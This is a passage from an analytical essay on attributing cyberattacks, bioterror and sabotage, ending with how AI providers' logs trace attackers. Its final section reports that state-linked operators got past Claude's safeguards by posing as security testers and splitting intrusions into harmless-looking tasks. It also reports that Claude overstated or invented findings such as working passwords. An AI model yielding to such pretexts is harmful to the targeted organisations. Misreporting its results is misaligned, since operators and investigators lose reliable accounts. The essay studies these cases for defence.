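Newer official figures measure slightly different things. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 859,532 complaints in 2024, nearly three times the roughly 300,000 a year it received when Third Way made its estimate. An arrest rate of 0.3% would now mean about 2,600 arrests a year. Germany's federal police reported that officers identified a suspect in about 32% of some 134,000 cybercrime cases in 2023. The German figure is so much higher partly because identifying a suspect is easier than arresting one, and partly because it excludes offences committed from abroad or from an unknown location, which are the hardest to attribute and the least likely to lead to an arrest.

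For state-linked operations, by contrast, Egloff and Smeets (2021) write in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that investigators have attributed much of the significant activity, contrary to conventional wisdom. A precise share is hard to give. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) logs politically relevant operations and who blamed whom for them, but it can include only operations that somebody discovered and made public, so any attribution rate calculated from it is probably too high.

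It is easier to measure how long an accusation takes.

| Operation | Became public | State accused | Time until formal accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures hack | November 2014 | North Korea | 25 days |
| WannaCry | May 2017 | North Korea | 7 months |
| NotPetya | June 2017 | Russia | 8 months |
| Winter Olympics | February 2018 | Russia | 32 months |
| SolarWinds | December 2020 | Russia | 4 months |
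| Microsoft Exchange | March 2021 | China | 4.5 months |
| Viasat satellite network | February 2022 | Russia | 2.5 months |
| Albanian government services | July 2022 | Iran | under 2 months |

The median is a little over four months. These are famous cases that all ended in an accusation, so they don't show how often investigators fail. Officials also sometimes identified the attacker before the public accusation. The Olympics accusation came in a US indictment in October 2020, more than two years after officials had privately named the GRU.

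Governments have several reasons to delay a public accusation or never make one. Kuehn, Decker and Rauhut point out in *Whodunit in Cyberspace* (2023) that an accusation can reveal secret sources and that a government may prefer to respond covertly. OODA Loop's *Hacking Blame Games Don't Work, Will Anything* (2024) suggests that the United States took months to blame Russia in 2016 and China in 2021 partly because it wasn't sure what an accusation would achieve. An attacker who judges by public accusations would underestimate how often governments identify attackers, which weakens deterrence.

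### Why bigger attacks are easier to trace

In *Tipping the Scales* (2015), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that deterrence can work against the worst cyberattacks despite online anonymity, even while it fails against petty ones. An ambitious attack on a well-defended target takes more preparation, which gives the attacker more chances to make a mistake. The victim also has more reason to pay for an investigation and to retaliate. Failures to deter attacks on low-value targets are therefore poor evidence about high-value ones.

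Suppose each step of an operation has a 2% chance of leaving a revealing clue. An operation with ten steps then has an 18% chance of leaving at least one, and an operation with a hundred steps has an 87% chance. Rid and Buchanan make a similar point by reversing the saying in computer security that a defender has to stop every attack while an intruder has to succeed only once. In attribution, the intruder has to avoid every mistake.

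Stuxnet needed extensive preparation. Its developers had to know the technical details of Iran's centrifuges and probably needed to test the worm on the same type of machine. Few governments could have done that. At the other extreme, a company that finds an intrusion with no obvious damage may repair its defences and never ask who was responsible.

Lindsay's argument about preparation is weaker than the one about investigative effort. Malware that spreads by itself can do enormous damage without much preparation. WannaCry disrupted hospitals and businesses in about 150 countries, but its creators did not have to plan an attack on each one. The attack did attract investigators from all over the world, so the argument about effort still holds. AI agents could further weaken the link between an attack's size and its preparation by doing steps that used to take a team, leaving fewer people who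 might expose the attackers, for example by posting a photo of the office.

Effort also takes time to produce results. Rid and Buchanan warn that in a crisis, political events may move faster than an investigation. Even the quickest accusation in the table took 25 days. That is fast enough to punish sabotage in peacetime, but too slow for a government that has to decide overnight whether an attack on its power grid is the start of a war.

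Attackers can also avoid a major investigation by keeping each operation small. Siebens and Pytlak (2025), in *Beyond Denial*, observe that most hostile activity online seeks disruption, money or information without provoking retaliation, and that its cumulative harm is large. A thousand million-dollar thefts cost victims as much as one billion-dollar theft, but none of them alone would justify as large an investigation.

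The spread of hacking tools affects small crimes and large attacks differently. The police can investigate only so many small crimes. If they can look into 1,000 cases a year and crimes rise from 10,000 to 100,000, the share they investigate falls from 10% to 1%, even if each investigation is as good as before. When more people could be responsible, each clue also leaves more suspects, and nobody will pay to gather the extra clues needed to solve a small crime. So small-time hackers have even less reason to fear arrest.

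After a large attack, investigators can drop other work and look for more evidence. Three more independent clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 20, are enough to make up for a pool of suspects a thousand times larger. Finding them is a lot of work for a stolen credit card, but very little compared with the harm from a national power failure. An attacker who wants concessions also has to reveal some of his interests, because a victim can't meet demands that nobody has made. The spread of hacking tools so far is therefore compatible with Lindsay's view that large attacks remain traceable.

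Diffusion could still make large attacks harder to attribute if it lets newcomers carry them out. Analysts recognise established groups by comparing their servers, code and habits with earlier cases, which a newcomer doesn't have. Solar Sunrise was eventually easy to solve because the teenagers were careless and two of them lived in California. A careful newcomer in a country that doesn't cooperate with the FBI would be much harder to identify. An established group could also imitate a newcomer by switching to common tools and new servers.

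### Does naming hackers change what they do?

Exposure often disrupts hackers for a while. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published a report identifying the Chinese army unit behind the hacking group APT1. Rid and Buchanan report that the group's activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal until nearly 160 days after the report. The operators of Careto took down their network within an hour of Kaspersky's report.

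Hackers who stop operating after a public attribution may have stopped because they lost their tools, rather than because they were named. Once a company publishes a group's servers and malware, other companies can block them, and the hackers have to rebuild. Two other groups, MiniDuke and Icefog, disappeared after Kaspersky exposed them without naming a suspect or even a country, so they can hardly have been reacting to an accusation. Blocking tools this way is deterrence by denial, or just disruption, and it would work equally well with thousands of possible culprits. But persistent groups recover quickly. After Kaspersky exposed the NetTraveler campaign, its operators moved their servers to Hong Kong and carried on.

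The best evidence that accusations can do more comes from China's theft of American business secrets. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese army officers. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that let the Treasury impose sanctions for cyberattacks. *In Search of Cyber Deterrence* (War on the Rocks, 2015) describes the order as part of a wider strategy of deterrence. That summer, newspapers reported that his administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. In September, Obama and President Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. The agreement didn't cover spying on governments.

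In 2016 FireEye reported that the intrusions it could attribute to China-based groups had fallen from dozens a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement can't have started it.

The timing fits the indictment better, since the fall began within months of it. But it also fits explanations that have little to do with American pressure. Xi was fighting corruption in the army, and officers who stole secrets for private companies on the side were an obvious target. At the end of 2015 he also reorganised the armed forces and brought military hacking under tighter central control. Much of the work later passed to China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were generally more skilled and harder to detect. If a smaller share of intrusions was detected as a result, FireEye's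 count would have fallen even if the number of intrusions had not.

Both explanations may be true, since American pressure may have given Xi another reason to rein in hackers he already wanted to control. But the improvement didn't last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was violating the agreement, and the next month the United States indicted two hackers who it said had worked with the Ministry of State Security. Still, the earlier indictments and the agreement may well have reduced the theft for two or three years.

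Part of the difficulty is that governments don't want to punish espionage too harshly because, as Siebens and Pytlak explain, governments spy on each other and don't want to suffer the same penalties. The United States got around this in 2015 by objecting only to theft for commercial gain, which it said it did not practise. It could then threaten sanctions without condemning its own intelligence agencies.

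More recent evidence is also discouraging. Western governments have tried sanctions, indictments and joint public accusations, but Hurel and Mott (2025), in *Rethinking cyber deterrence in a multipolar world*, find it unclear whether deterrence has meaningfully reduced the frequency, scale or severity of attacks. Accused governments usually deny responsibility. After the joint accusation over Microsoft Exchange, a Chinese spokesperson said the published technical details did not form a complete chain of evidence. Kuehn and colleagues think such criticism has some force when accusers publish little proof and claim only low confidence. Rid and Buchanan worried in 2014 about "attribution fatigue", in which hackers who are repeatedly accused without consequences learn that getting caught doesn't matter.

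The 2015 agreement also depended on dealing with a single government that could give its hackers orders. Obama could threaten Chinese companies and negotiate with Xi, who had at least some power to stop the theft. No one could have signed a similar agreement on behalf of thousands of independent criminals.

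## When has "only they could have done it" been wrong?

Accusers have relied on "only they could have done it" in real cases, with mixed results. The claim can be wrong in four ways. An insider at a capable organisation may act without its approval. Someone may steal or leak the capability. An actor nobody suspected may already have had it. Or the task may be easier than investigators believed, so many more actors could have done it.

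### Insiders: the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The letters carried the date of the 11 September attacks and phrases such as "Death to America", as if an Islamist group had written them. But the spores belonged to the Ames strain, which scientists had found in nature only once, in a dead cow in Texas in 1981, so the sender had almost certainly got the bacteria from a laboratory.

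The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) explains how investigators listed the laboratories that held the strain. They could not be sure that the government's register of laboratories working with anthrax was complete, so they also used transfer records, interviews, scientific papers and inventories subpoenaed from more than 100 high-containment laboratories. They found 15 American laboratories and three foreign ones that held the strain.

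Investigators then collected 1,070 samples, covering every Ames culture they knew of, and tested them for four mutations that scientists had found in the mailed spores. Eight samples had all four. Investigators used records to trace those eight to a single flask at USAMRIID, the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. Bruce Ivins, a senior anthrax researcher there, looked after the flask.

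| Group | Size |
|---|---|
| People investigators examined as possible suspects | more than 1,000 |
| Laboratories known to hold the strain | 18 |
| People who might have had access to the flask or material from it since 1997 | up to 419 |
| People with access to the flask's laboratory in September and October 2001 | 14 |

The strength of evidence needed depends heavily on which of the last two rows counts as the suspect list. With 14 equally likely suspects, investigators need a likelihood ratio of 247 to be 95% sure, and with 419 they need about 7,900. Investigators focused on the 14 partly because the letters mentioned 11 September, which suggested recent work. But somebody could have taken a sample years earlier. Ivins's log of the flask left out at least 14 withdrawals, and the blog emptywheel quotes a former USAMRIID officer who thought stealing some anthrax would have been "very easy".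 The Department of Justice says it also checked the people on the longer list and found nothing remarkable.

Before the genetic work was complete, the strain had led investigators to Steven Hatfill, who was innocent. He had worked at USAMRIID from 1997 to 1999 and had almost unrestricted access to the Ames strain. Eight people gave his name to the FBI in the first four months. He had prepared presentations about anthrax letters, and two days before each mailing he had refilled a prescription for an antibiotic that treats anthrax. According to Truthout, Attorney General John Ashcroft publicly called him a "person of interest", agents watched him around the clock, and he lost his job at Louisiana State University.

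The presentations turned out to be ordinary work in biological defence, and the antibiotic was at least partly for a persistent sinus and bronchial infection. Investigators had drawn up their list by looking for people who knew about anthrax, so Hatfill's knowledge of it did little to set him apart from the others. He was finally cleared because he had never had access to the area where USAMRIID kept the flask. The government later paid him $5.8 million and sent him a letter of exoneration, according to a press report that emptywheel quotes.

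The link between the flask and the letters was also less certain than the Department of Justice claimed. In 2011 the National Research Council, which reviewed the science at the FBI's request, concluded that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another laboratory's culture, and the FBI's instructions for preparing samples had been too loose to ensure comparable samples. The council also wanted a more thorough review of inconsistent traces of Ames DNA from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme.

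Later audits raised more doubts. The US Government Accountability Office's *Anthrax* (2014) found that the tests were generally valid but that one of the four contractors had skipped a key check. Scientific American's *FBI's 2001 Anthrax Attack Probe Was Seriously Flawed* reports that one test had a false negative rate of 43%. If that rate applied to the whole collection, a second flask with all four mutations would have had at least a 43% chance of being missed. In 2007, an FBI team recommended experiments to find out whether the mutations were unique to Ivins's flask, but according to PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation*, nobody carried them out.

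Ivins never stood trial because he took his own life in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. The Department of Justice closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone. It relied heavily on his working hours. In September 2001 he spent more than 31 hours in the high-containment laboratory on evenings and weekends, compared with less than nine hours in the first seven months of that year, and he could give no scientific reason for it. These records don't depend on the genetics, but they would be much weaker evidence if the spores had come from somewhere else.

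The department ruled out some of the other people with access because they lacked the necessary skill. That reasoning looks weak, because the National Research Council found no scientific basis for judging how much skill the attacker needed. The department had firmer grounds for ruling out others. Ivins had sent some of the material to a commercial laboratory in the Midwest, where 42 people had access to it. Thirty-seven of them worked full shifts on both 17 and 18 September, which left no time for the 16-hour drive to the mailbox in New Jersey and back.

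If the department was right about Ivins, the list of laboratories was accurate and the attacker worked in one of them, but the US Army had not ordered the attack. If the flask had belonged to a hostile government, American leaders might well have blamed that government. Anthropic's partner list for Mythos Preview is similar, because anyone who works for a partner could act without the partner's knowledge.

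### Theft and leaks: hacking tools that escaped

Until the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April 2017, an investigator who recognised the tool in an intrusion could reasonably have suspected the US National Security Agency (NSA), which had kept it secret. Because the release was public, investigators at least had warning, before WannaCry and NotPetya, that this reasoning no longer held. How the Shadow Brokers got the NSA's tools is still not publicly known.

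A related tool had spread earlier without any such warning. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group it called Buckeye had been using a version of DoublePulsar, a back door from the same collection, since March 2016, 13 months before the Shadow Brokers published it. Anyone who found DoublePulsar on a computer during those months and reasoned that only the NSA had it could have blamed the wrong country.

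Symantec's best guess was that Buckeye had captured some of the traffic from an attack with the original tool and built its own version. If so, the owner exposed the tool by using it. Exploits that a restricted AI model writes have the same weakness, since a victim who records one can reuse it without access to the model.

A more recent case is Coruna, a collection of 23 exploits for breaking into iPhones. Help Net Security's *Coruna* sets out three sightings by Google's researchers in 2025:

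- in February, a customer of a commercial surveillance company was using it;
- in July, a suspected Russian espionage group used it against visitors to Ukrainian websites;
- in December, it turned up on fake Chinese gambling and cryptocurrency sites.

Google attributes the last campaign to a financially motivated group operating from China. It does not know how the tools spread but suspects an active market for second-hand exploits. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company iVerify also saw similarities to earlier tools from actors affiliated with the US government. An analyst who recognised Coruna in July 2025 might therefore have suspected a surveillance company, one of its customers or the United States. All three suspicions would have been wrong if Google was right about the Russians.

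Within a year, Coruna went from being used against selected targets to mass crime. The suspects for a given intrusion depended on its date, but outsiders couldn't know when each transfer of the tool happened. Help Net Security notes that Coruna mostly exploited flaws that were years old, and that Apple had fixed most or all of them. A spying tool can therefore become much less effective and still mislead investigators who associate it with its first owner.

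Insiders can cause such leaks too. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former manager at Trenchant, a hacking-tools business owned by the US defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty to selling at least eight of Trenchant's secret exploits to a Russian broker that advertised the Russian government among its customers. If one of those exploits had been used in an attack before the theft was discovered, investigators would have suspected Trenchant and the governments it supplied, and might not have considered Russia.

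### Hidden capability: smallpox

A smallpox case today would seem to have very few possible sources. The last natural case was in 1977, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Since then, governments have concentrated the known remaining samples in two official stores, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the other at a Russian state laboratory in Koltsovo, Siberia. If someone caught smallpox, investigators would naturally ask which of the two stores the virus came from.

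Blaming a smallpox release on the keepers of the official stores assumes that those stores hold all the remaining virus. In July 2014, workers clearing out a storage room at the National Institutes of Health, near Washington, found six vials from the 1950s labeled as smallpox. Tests showed that two still contained live virus. The vials had been forgotten rather than hidden, in a country that had kept one of the official stores for decades.

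Governments have also deliberately hidden dangerous capabilities. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who defected to the United States in 1992, said the programme had produced smallpox as a weapon while the Soviet Union publicly supported eradicating the disease. For years, a list based on official declarations would have included the Soviet smallpox store but described it as a research site.

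Adding suspected secret stocks to the list can introduce other errors. In 2002 The Washington Post reported that US intelligence reviewers believed Iraq, North Korea and others had undeclared smallpox. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American investigators found no evidence that the country had kept any. The two-store list was too short in 2002 because it omitted the vials near Washington. The intelligence list omitted them too, and probably included Iraq wrongly.

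With smallpox, a suspect missing from the list is a real possibility. Someone could have the virus without knowing it, and monitoring the official repositories in Atlanta and Koltsovo could not reveal that.

### Easier than it looked: horsepox and Nord Stream

Even a complete inventory of smallpox stocks would no longer prove that only their holders could have caused an outbreak. In 2018 a Canadian team led by the virologist David Evans published an account of recreating horsepox, a relative of smallpox that probably no longer circulates in nature, from synthetic DNA instead of a natural sample. The researchers wanted a safer vaccine, and horsepox is not known to be a serious danger to people. But the work was strong evidence that a skilled team could recreate a virus of this family without access to a stored sample.

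In 2015, WHO's advisers concluded that advances in synthetic biology meant nobody could rule out the return of smallpox, even if both official stores, in Atlanta and Koltsovo, were destroyed. As far as anyone knows, no one has recreated smallpox, and doing so would still take expertise that few people have. But the suspects in an outbreak would now include anyone with that expertise, not just the holders of a sample, and no government has a list of those people. A match between an outbreak strain and one from Atlanta or Koltsovo would still be useful evidence, but investigators could no longer treat it as conclusive.

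Tasks can also look harder than they are. In late 2001 an Army scientist said publicly that someone had turned the mailed anthrax spores into a weapon, which would have suggested a state programme. More sensitive tests found no added coating, and in 2008 he called his statement an honest mistake.

The same error occurred on a larger scale after 26 September 2022, when explosions in the Baltic Sea ruptured three of the four Nord Stream pipelines, which were built to carry Russian gas to Germany. Many officials and analysts thought only a state could have attacked pipelines 70 to 80 metres down in closely watched waters. In April 2023 the Swedish prosecutor leading his country's investigation still said his main theory was that a state was behind it, directly or indirectly.

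People blamed the Nord Stream explosions on states they already distrusted. DC News' *Fost ofițer ucrainean, acuzat de aruncarea în aer a conductelor Nord Stream*, a Romanian report citing the BBC, says the West suspected Moscow, although governments did not accuse it directly. There were reports of suspicious Russian naval movements before the explosions. President Putin blamed the "Anglo-Saxons", meaning the United States and Britain.

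Sweden and Denmark closed their investigations without naming anyone, but German prosecutors came to focus on a small group of Ukrainians and the *Andromeda*, a 15-metre sailing yacht they had allegedly chartered in Rostock. Samples from the boat contained traces of explosives. The prosecutors accuse Serhii Kuznetsov, a 50-year-old former Ukrainian officer, of leading the operation with six others. They say he entered Germany on a forged passport about three weeks before the explosions, according to Outlook India's *Who Is Serhii Kuznetsov, The Ukrainian Ex-Officer On Trial Over Nord Stream?*

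Kuznetsov's trial in Hamburg opened on 14 October 2026. He has denied involvement and has chosen not to testify. His lawyers say the evidence is only circumstantial, that the pipelines were a legitimate military target, and that he cannot defend himself properly because Ukrainian law requires him to keep military secrets. On 27 October, the court rejected the request to end the trial, according to Associated Press' *German court rejects bid to end Ukrainian ex-officer's trial over Nord Stream* (2026).

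The court has since heard evidence on whether a small crew could have done it. On 10 November a mine-clearance diver from the German armed forces testified that qualified divers could have carried out the attack from the *Andromeda* if they had planned and rehearsed it thoroughly, according to Kommersant's *Немецкий суд погрузился на самое дно*. A week later a harbour master described five men and a woman who paid in cash and bought an unusual amount of fuel. dpa-AFX's *Nord-Stream-Prozess* adds that a recreational sailor remembered seeing the yacht near Bornholm, the Danish island close to the explosions, and said the crew avoided other sailors and spoke a Slavic language. None of this testimony places anyone at the pipelines, and the court has not decided whether Kuznetsov is guilty.

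Other proceedings may take longer. Babel's *The trial of Ukrainian Serhiy Kuznetsov* (2026) says German investigators issued arrest warrants for six Ukrainians in August 2025. One of them, Volodymyr Zhuravliov, is in custody in Croatia awaiting extradition. Kyiv Independent's *Germany puts Ukrainian on trial over Nord Stream sabotage* (2026) reports that Polish authorities had detained him the year before, but a court there refused to hand him over to Germany. 72news.ru's *Суд в Гамбурге анонсировал заслушивание экспертов по делу о «Северных потоках»* (2026), a Russian report relaying the state news agency RIA Novosti, says the Hamburg court has scheduled more than 40 hearings running to mid-June 2027.

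If the prosecutors are right, a non-state crew was capable of doing it, though a state may still have sponsored them. The indictment alleges that the crew acted on behalf of Ukrainian state agencies, which prosecutors have not identified. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy denies that Ukraine was involved. A crew of seven with a rented yacht could have worked for any of dozens of governments, or for a wealthy private backer, so capability does little to identify the sponsor. The prosecutors' case depends on travel records, the boat and witnesses.

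The difference in cost to the attacker also matters for deterrence. A government that believes such an attack requires a navy will watch other countries' navies and see no reason to look closely at a yacht, or to make its owner keep better records of who charters it.

### When the inference held

In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, fell ill with smallpox and later died of it. The disease had stopped circulating, and she worked one floor above a laboratory that studied it, so suspicion immediately fell on the laboratory. The strain from her body matched one that its staff had been handling at the time, and an official inquiry concluded that she had caught it there. Having so few possible sources helped identify the laboratory, but how the virus reached her remained in dispute. The following year a court acquitted the university of breaking safety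 law.

The poisoning in Salisbury is a harder test, because the accused government denied involvement. On 4 March 2018, someone tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence (GRU) officer who had spied for Britain. His daughter Yulia also fell critically ill. Eight days later, Prime Minister Theresa May told Parliament that Russia was "highly likely" to be responsible. Government scientists had identified the poison as a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that the Soviet Union had secretly developed.

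May argued not only that Russia had made such agents and could still make them, but also that it had a record of state-sponsored killings and saw some defectors as legitimate targets. She allowed for one other explanation, that Russia had lost control of the agent and let others get hold of it.

It was reasonable to allow for the possibility that the poison had left state control. In 1995 a nerve agent killed the Russian banker Ivan Kivelidi, and a chemist from the Soviet programme later told investigators that he had sold some of the poison. In April 2018 the British laboratory at Porton Down said it had identified the nerve agent used in Salisbury but not its precise source. As with the uranium found in Libya, it was easier to identify the material than the people who had supplied it.

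Russia replied that other countries could have made the Novichok agent, and named Britain, the United States, Sweden, Slovakia and the Czech Republic as possible sources. That May the Czech president, Miloš Zeman, said his country had produced a small quantity of a similar agent for testing the year before. So a claim that only Russia could have made a Novichok would have been false, even though Russia was the right suspect.

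Evidence about individual people settled the matter for most outside observers. In September 2018 British police charged two men who had travelled under the names Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov. Cameras had recorded them in Salisbury the day before the attack, and officers had found traces of the nerve agent in their London hotel room. They returned to Moscow on the evening of the poisoning. BBC's *Novichok inquiry* identifies them as Alexander Mishkin and Anatoliy Chepiga, both Russian intelligence officers, and says police later named a third officer, Denis Sergeev, who had been in London under an alias.

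In June 2018 Dawn Sturgess came into contact with Novichok in a perfume bottle that her partner had found, and she died on 8 July. In December 2025 Lord Hughes, a former judge, published the findings of the public inquiry into her death. According to Serjeants' Inn Chambers' *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry* (2025), he concluded that the GRU men had discarded the bottle after the Skripal attack. Chemistry World's *Public inquiry into death of Dawn Sturgess from Novichok poisoning concludes* reports that he found that the agent most likely came from the same batch as the one used in that attack, and that Russia had produced it.

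Hello Rayo's *Novichok inquiry* also quotes Hughes's conclusion that the operation "must have been authorised at the highest level, by President Putin". The word "must" suggests that he inferred this from the nature of the operation rather than from seeing a written order by Putin. He also heard secret intelligence in closed hearings, and outsiders can't assess that evidence. Russia called the findings "tasteless fairy tales", according to BBC's *Putin 'morally responsible for Dawn Sturgess death'*.

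Britain could not wait for all this evidence before responding. It announced the expulsion of 23 Russian diplomats two days after May's statement, and by the end of March allied countries had expelled more than 100 others. Police did not charge anyone until about five months later. Governments can reverse an expulsion if they turn out to be wrong. The evidence Britain had made public by March 2018 was enough to justify expulsions, but it would have been weak grounds for a violent response.

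## What evidence is gained when AI capability sits behind a few providers?

The author of a downloaded hacking tool rarely learns who is running it. But an attacker using an AI model on a provider's servers has to send each instruction to the company and wait for the reply, so the company collects a record of the attack as it happens.

Suppose George, the hacker in Greece from the first section, gives his break-in to a hosted model. The provider could then have:

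- his **account**, with an email address, perhaps a phone number, and the internet addresses he connects from;
- his **payments**;
- his **prompts** and the model's replies, which may include the target's name and stolen files;
- the **timing** of his requests, including how many he sends per second;
- **links** between sessions, such as the same list of targets reappearing under a new account.

If George runs an open-weight model on his own computer, nobody has any of this evidence, though the victim still has traces on its own machines. If he rents processors instead, the rental company may know that he rented them, but usually not what he ran.

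A provider's records can be very strong evidence of which account an attacker used. Suppose the computer in San Francisco logged 40 commands, and one of the provider's ten million accounts received the same 40 from the model moments earlier. If an innocent account would match by chance one time in a billion, the likelihood ratio is a billion, and the account is 99% likely to be the source. A provider can search all ten million accounts, far more than the number of people detectives could interview. But the victim has to ask the right company before that company deletes the records.

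Matching an attack's commands to a provider's logs identifies the model and the account, but not the person using the account. If three in ten accounts used for attacks were stolen, the registered owner would be the attacker only 70% of the time, however closely the commands match.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

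The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Their software also split each intrusion into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Both tactics worked until the sustained activity triggered detection. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

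Each victim could see only the intrusion into its own network, but Anthropic saw the same operators working on many targets at once. It could also see how they divided the work between Claude and humans. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the volume of requests and their pace, which reached several operations per second. It also found evidence that the operators later passed their access to other teams, which points to an organisation rather than a lone hacker.

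A provider's logs can contain false statements, though. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. If a log describes a database theft, investigators still need to ask the victim whether anything is missing.

The published evidence does little to connect the campaign to China. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic made the attribution with "high confidence", but its report doesn't explain why. The report includes no internet addresses or server names, and doesn't link GTG-1002 to any hacking group that other analysts have studied. The targets would interest many intelligence services, and the hackers mostly used free security-testing tools. Anthropic called the operation well-resourced and professionally coordinated, but ten months later its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*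 (2026) warned that sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind an attack.

Critics objected to the lack of evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations can look for in their own networks. Anthropic may have wanted to protect its sources and methods, as governments often do. But outsiders who accept the attribution are trusting Anthropic's judgement without checking its evidence.

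This dependence on companies is common. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites AI companies' own analyses as the evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyber operations. The gap in public evidence need not weaken deterrence, because the hackers know whether Anthropic was right. The gap would be a bigger problem for a government asking its allies to join sanctions.

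### Operators without sponsors

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In several of them, Anthropic learned a lot about the operators but much less about who they worked for.

| Case | Operators, according to Anthropic | Sponsor, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006: spying on Ukrainian and European governments | Included a Russian speaker called "JackPoterz" online | Consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group |
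| GTG-10007: hacking aimed at about 50 organisations | Included two computing students at a university in Hunan, China | None named |
| GTG-54002: about 70 fake news sites | LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Unidentified customers |
| GTG-50029: hacking European political parties | One French-speaking activist | None named |

The attribution of GTG-20006 is easier to check than that of GTG-1002. Anthropic published technical indicators and explained that the operator's language, methods and targets fitted Russian espionage. Two months earlier, Microsoft had described the same way of attacking hotel guests over Wi-Fi, so outsiders can compare the two accounts.

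The students in Hunan are an example of a known operator with an uncertain sponsor. Anthropic knew what they were studying, and that one had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Anthropic calls their work espionage, and they collected material that matched the priorities of state intelligence. But the intrusions they carried out by hand were all against Chinese organisations. They might have been working for the state, or building up a collection of exploits to impress an employer.

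Providers may also need outside help to know where to look. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigators behind All Eyes on Wagner. The operation ran through a local radio station, and its operator's account contained staff contracts, scripts and forged government documents.

OpenAI had similar difficulty identifying the sponsors of two covert propaganda campaigns, one from Russia and one from Iran, described in its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for unnamed superiors. OpenAI could therefore tell that they answered to someone but couldn't identify those superiors. The Iranian campaign looked like the work of a company for hire, which OpenAI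 also couldn't identify.

Operators' reports can be as unreliable as a model's. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* notes that the Russians asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, including ones they had no part in. A government that treated their reports as confessions would have blamed them for what other people had done.

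In 2025, Google found a different kind of clue in an experimental piece of malware called PROMPTFLUX, which contained an access key for Google's Gemini model. While running, the malware used the key to have Gemini rewrite its code. Anyone who captured the malware also had the key, which Google could look up. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) cites Google as having identified at least five malware families that call language models in this way.

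These are the cases that companies noticed and chose to publish. In another analysis, Anthropic counted 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but it has publicly described the people behind only a few of them.

### Checking who the customers are

Providers can make it easier to trace an account to a person by checking customers' identities. Anthropic can require proof of identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as someone reselling access or using Claude from Russia, Iran or China, where it doesn't offer the service. It bans accounts that fail the check. Many attackers will never seem suspicious enough to be checked.

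Providers that restrict access, as with Mythos Preview and Astra's strongest cyber features, check users before granting it. Since February 2026, OpenAI has also run Trusted Access for Cyber, in which people verify their identity to get fuller help with security work.

Suppose investigators know which model an attacker used but can't match the attack to an account. Their one clue, such as the attacker's working hours, fits one customer in a hundred. If the model has ten million customers, that leaves 100,000 suspects. If only 5,000 verified people can use it, that leaves 50, and the provider knows their names and employers.

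Anthropic has found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos models or on Fable, its strongest model for the general public. But GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking hacker, pursued more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and a related campaign attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. Every attempt to reach the model failed.

Safeguards also pushed researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, towards other models. They had tried to copy Fable's cyber skills, but switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and an American competitor's model, which they thought were less well protected. In both cases, deterrence by denial explains the behaviour better than fear of punishment does. There may also have been misuse that Anthropic didn't detect.

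Identity checks can make a mistaken attribution more convincing. GTG-50020 also tricked people into completing genuine identity checks for other services, then took over their verified sessions. If someone did this to an AI provider, the account would be backed by an innocent person's name and authentic documents. Investigators might be more confident in the wrong suspect than if the account had been anonymous.

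### When the logs point to the wrong person

Hackers already use other people's accounts. Anthropic says a stolen access key gives the thief "cover" because the activity appears under the owner's name. Hackers linked to ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The French-speaking activist GTG-50029 worked for a month using only stolen keys, switching between them so that the malicious requests blended in with the owners' own.

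An investigator who traced those attacks to an account would have found another victim, like Karen in Arkansas. Anthropic recognised that the keys in these cases were stolen. A provider could detect stolen keys by spotting requests that don't fit the customer's usual work, but this is harder when the customer is a security company whose staff test software for flaws every day.

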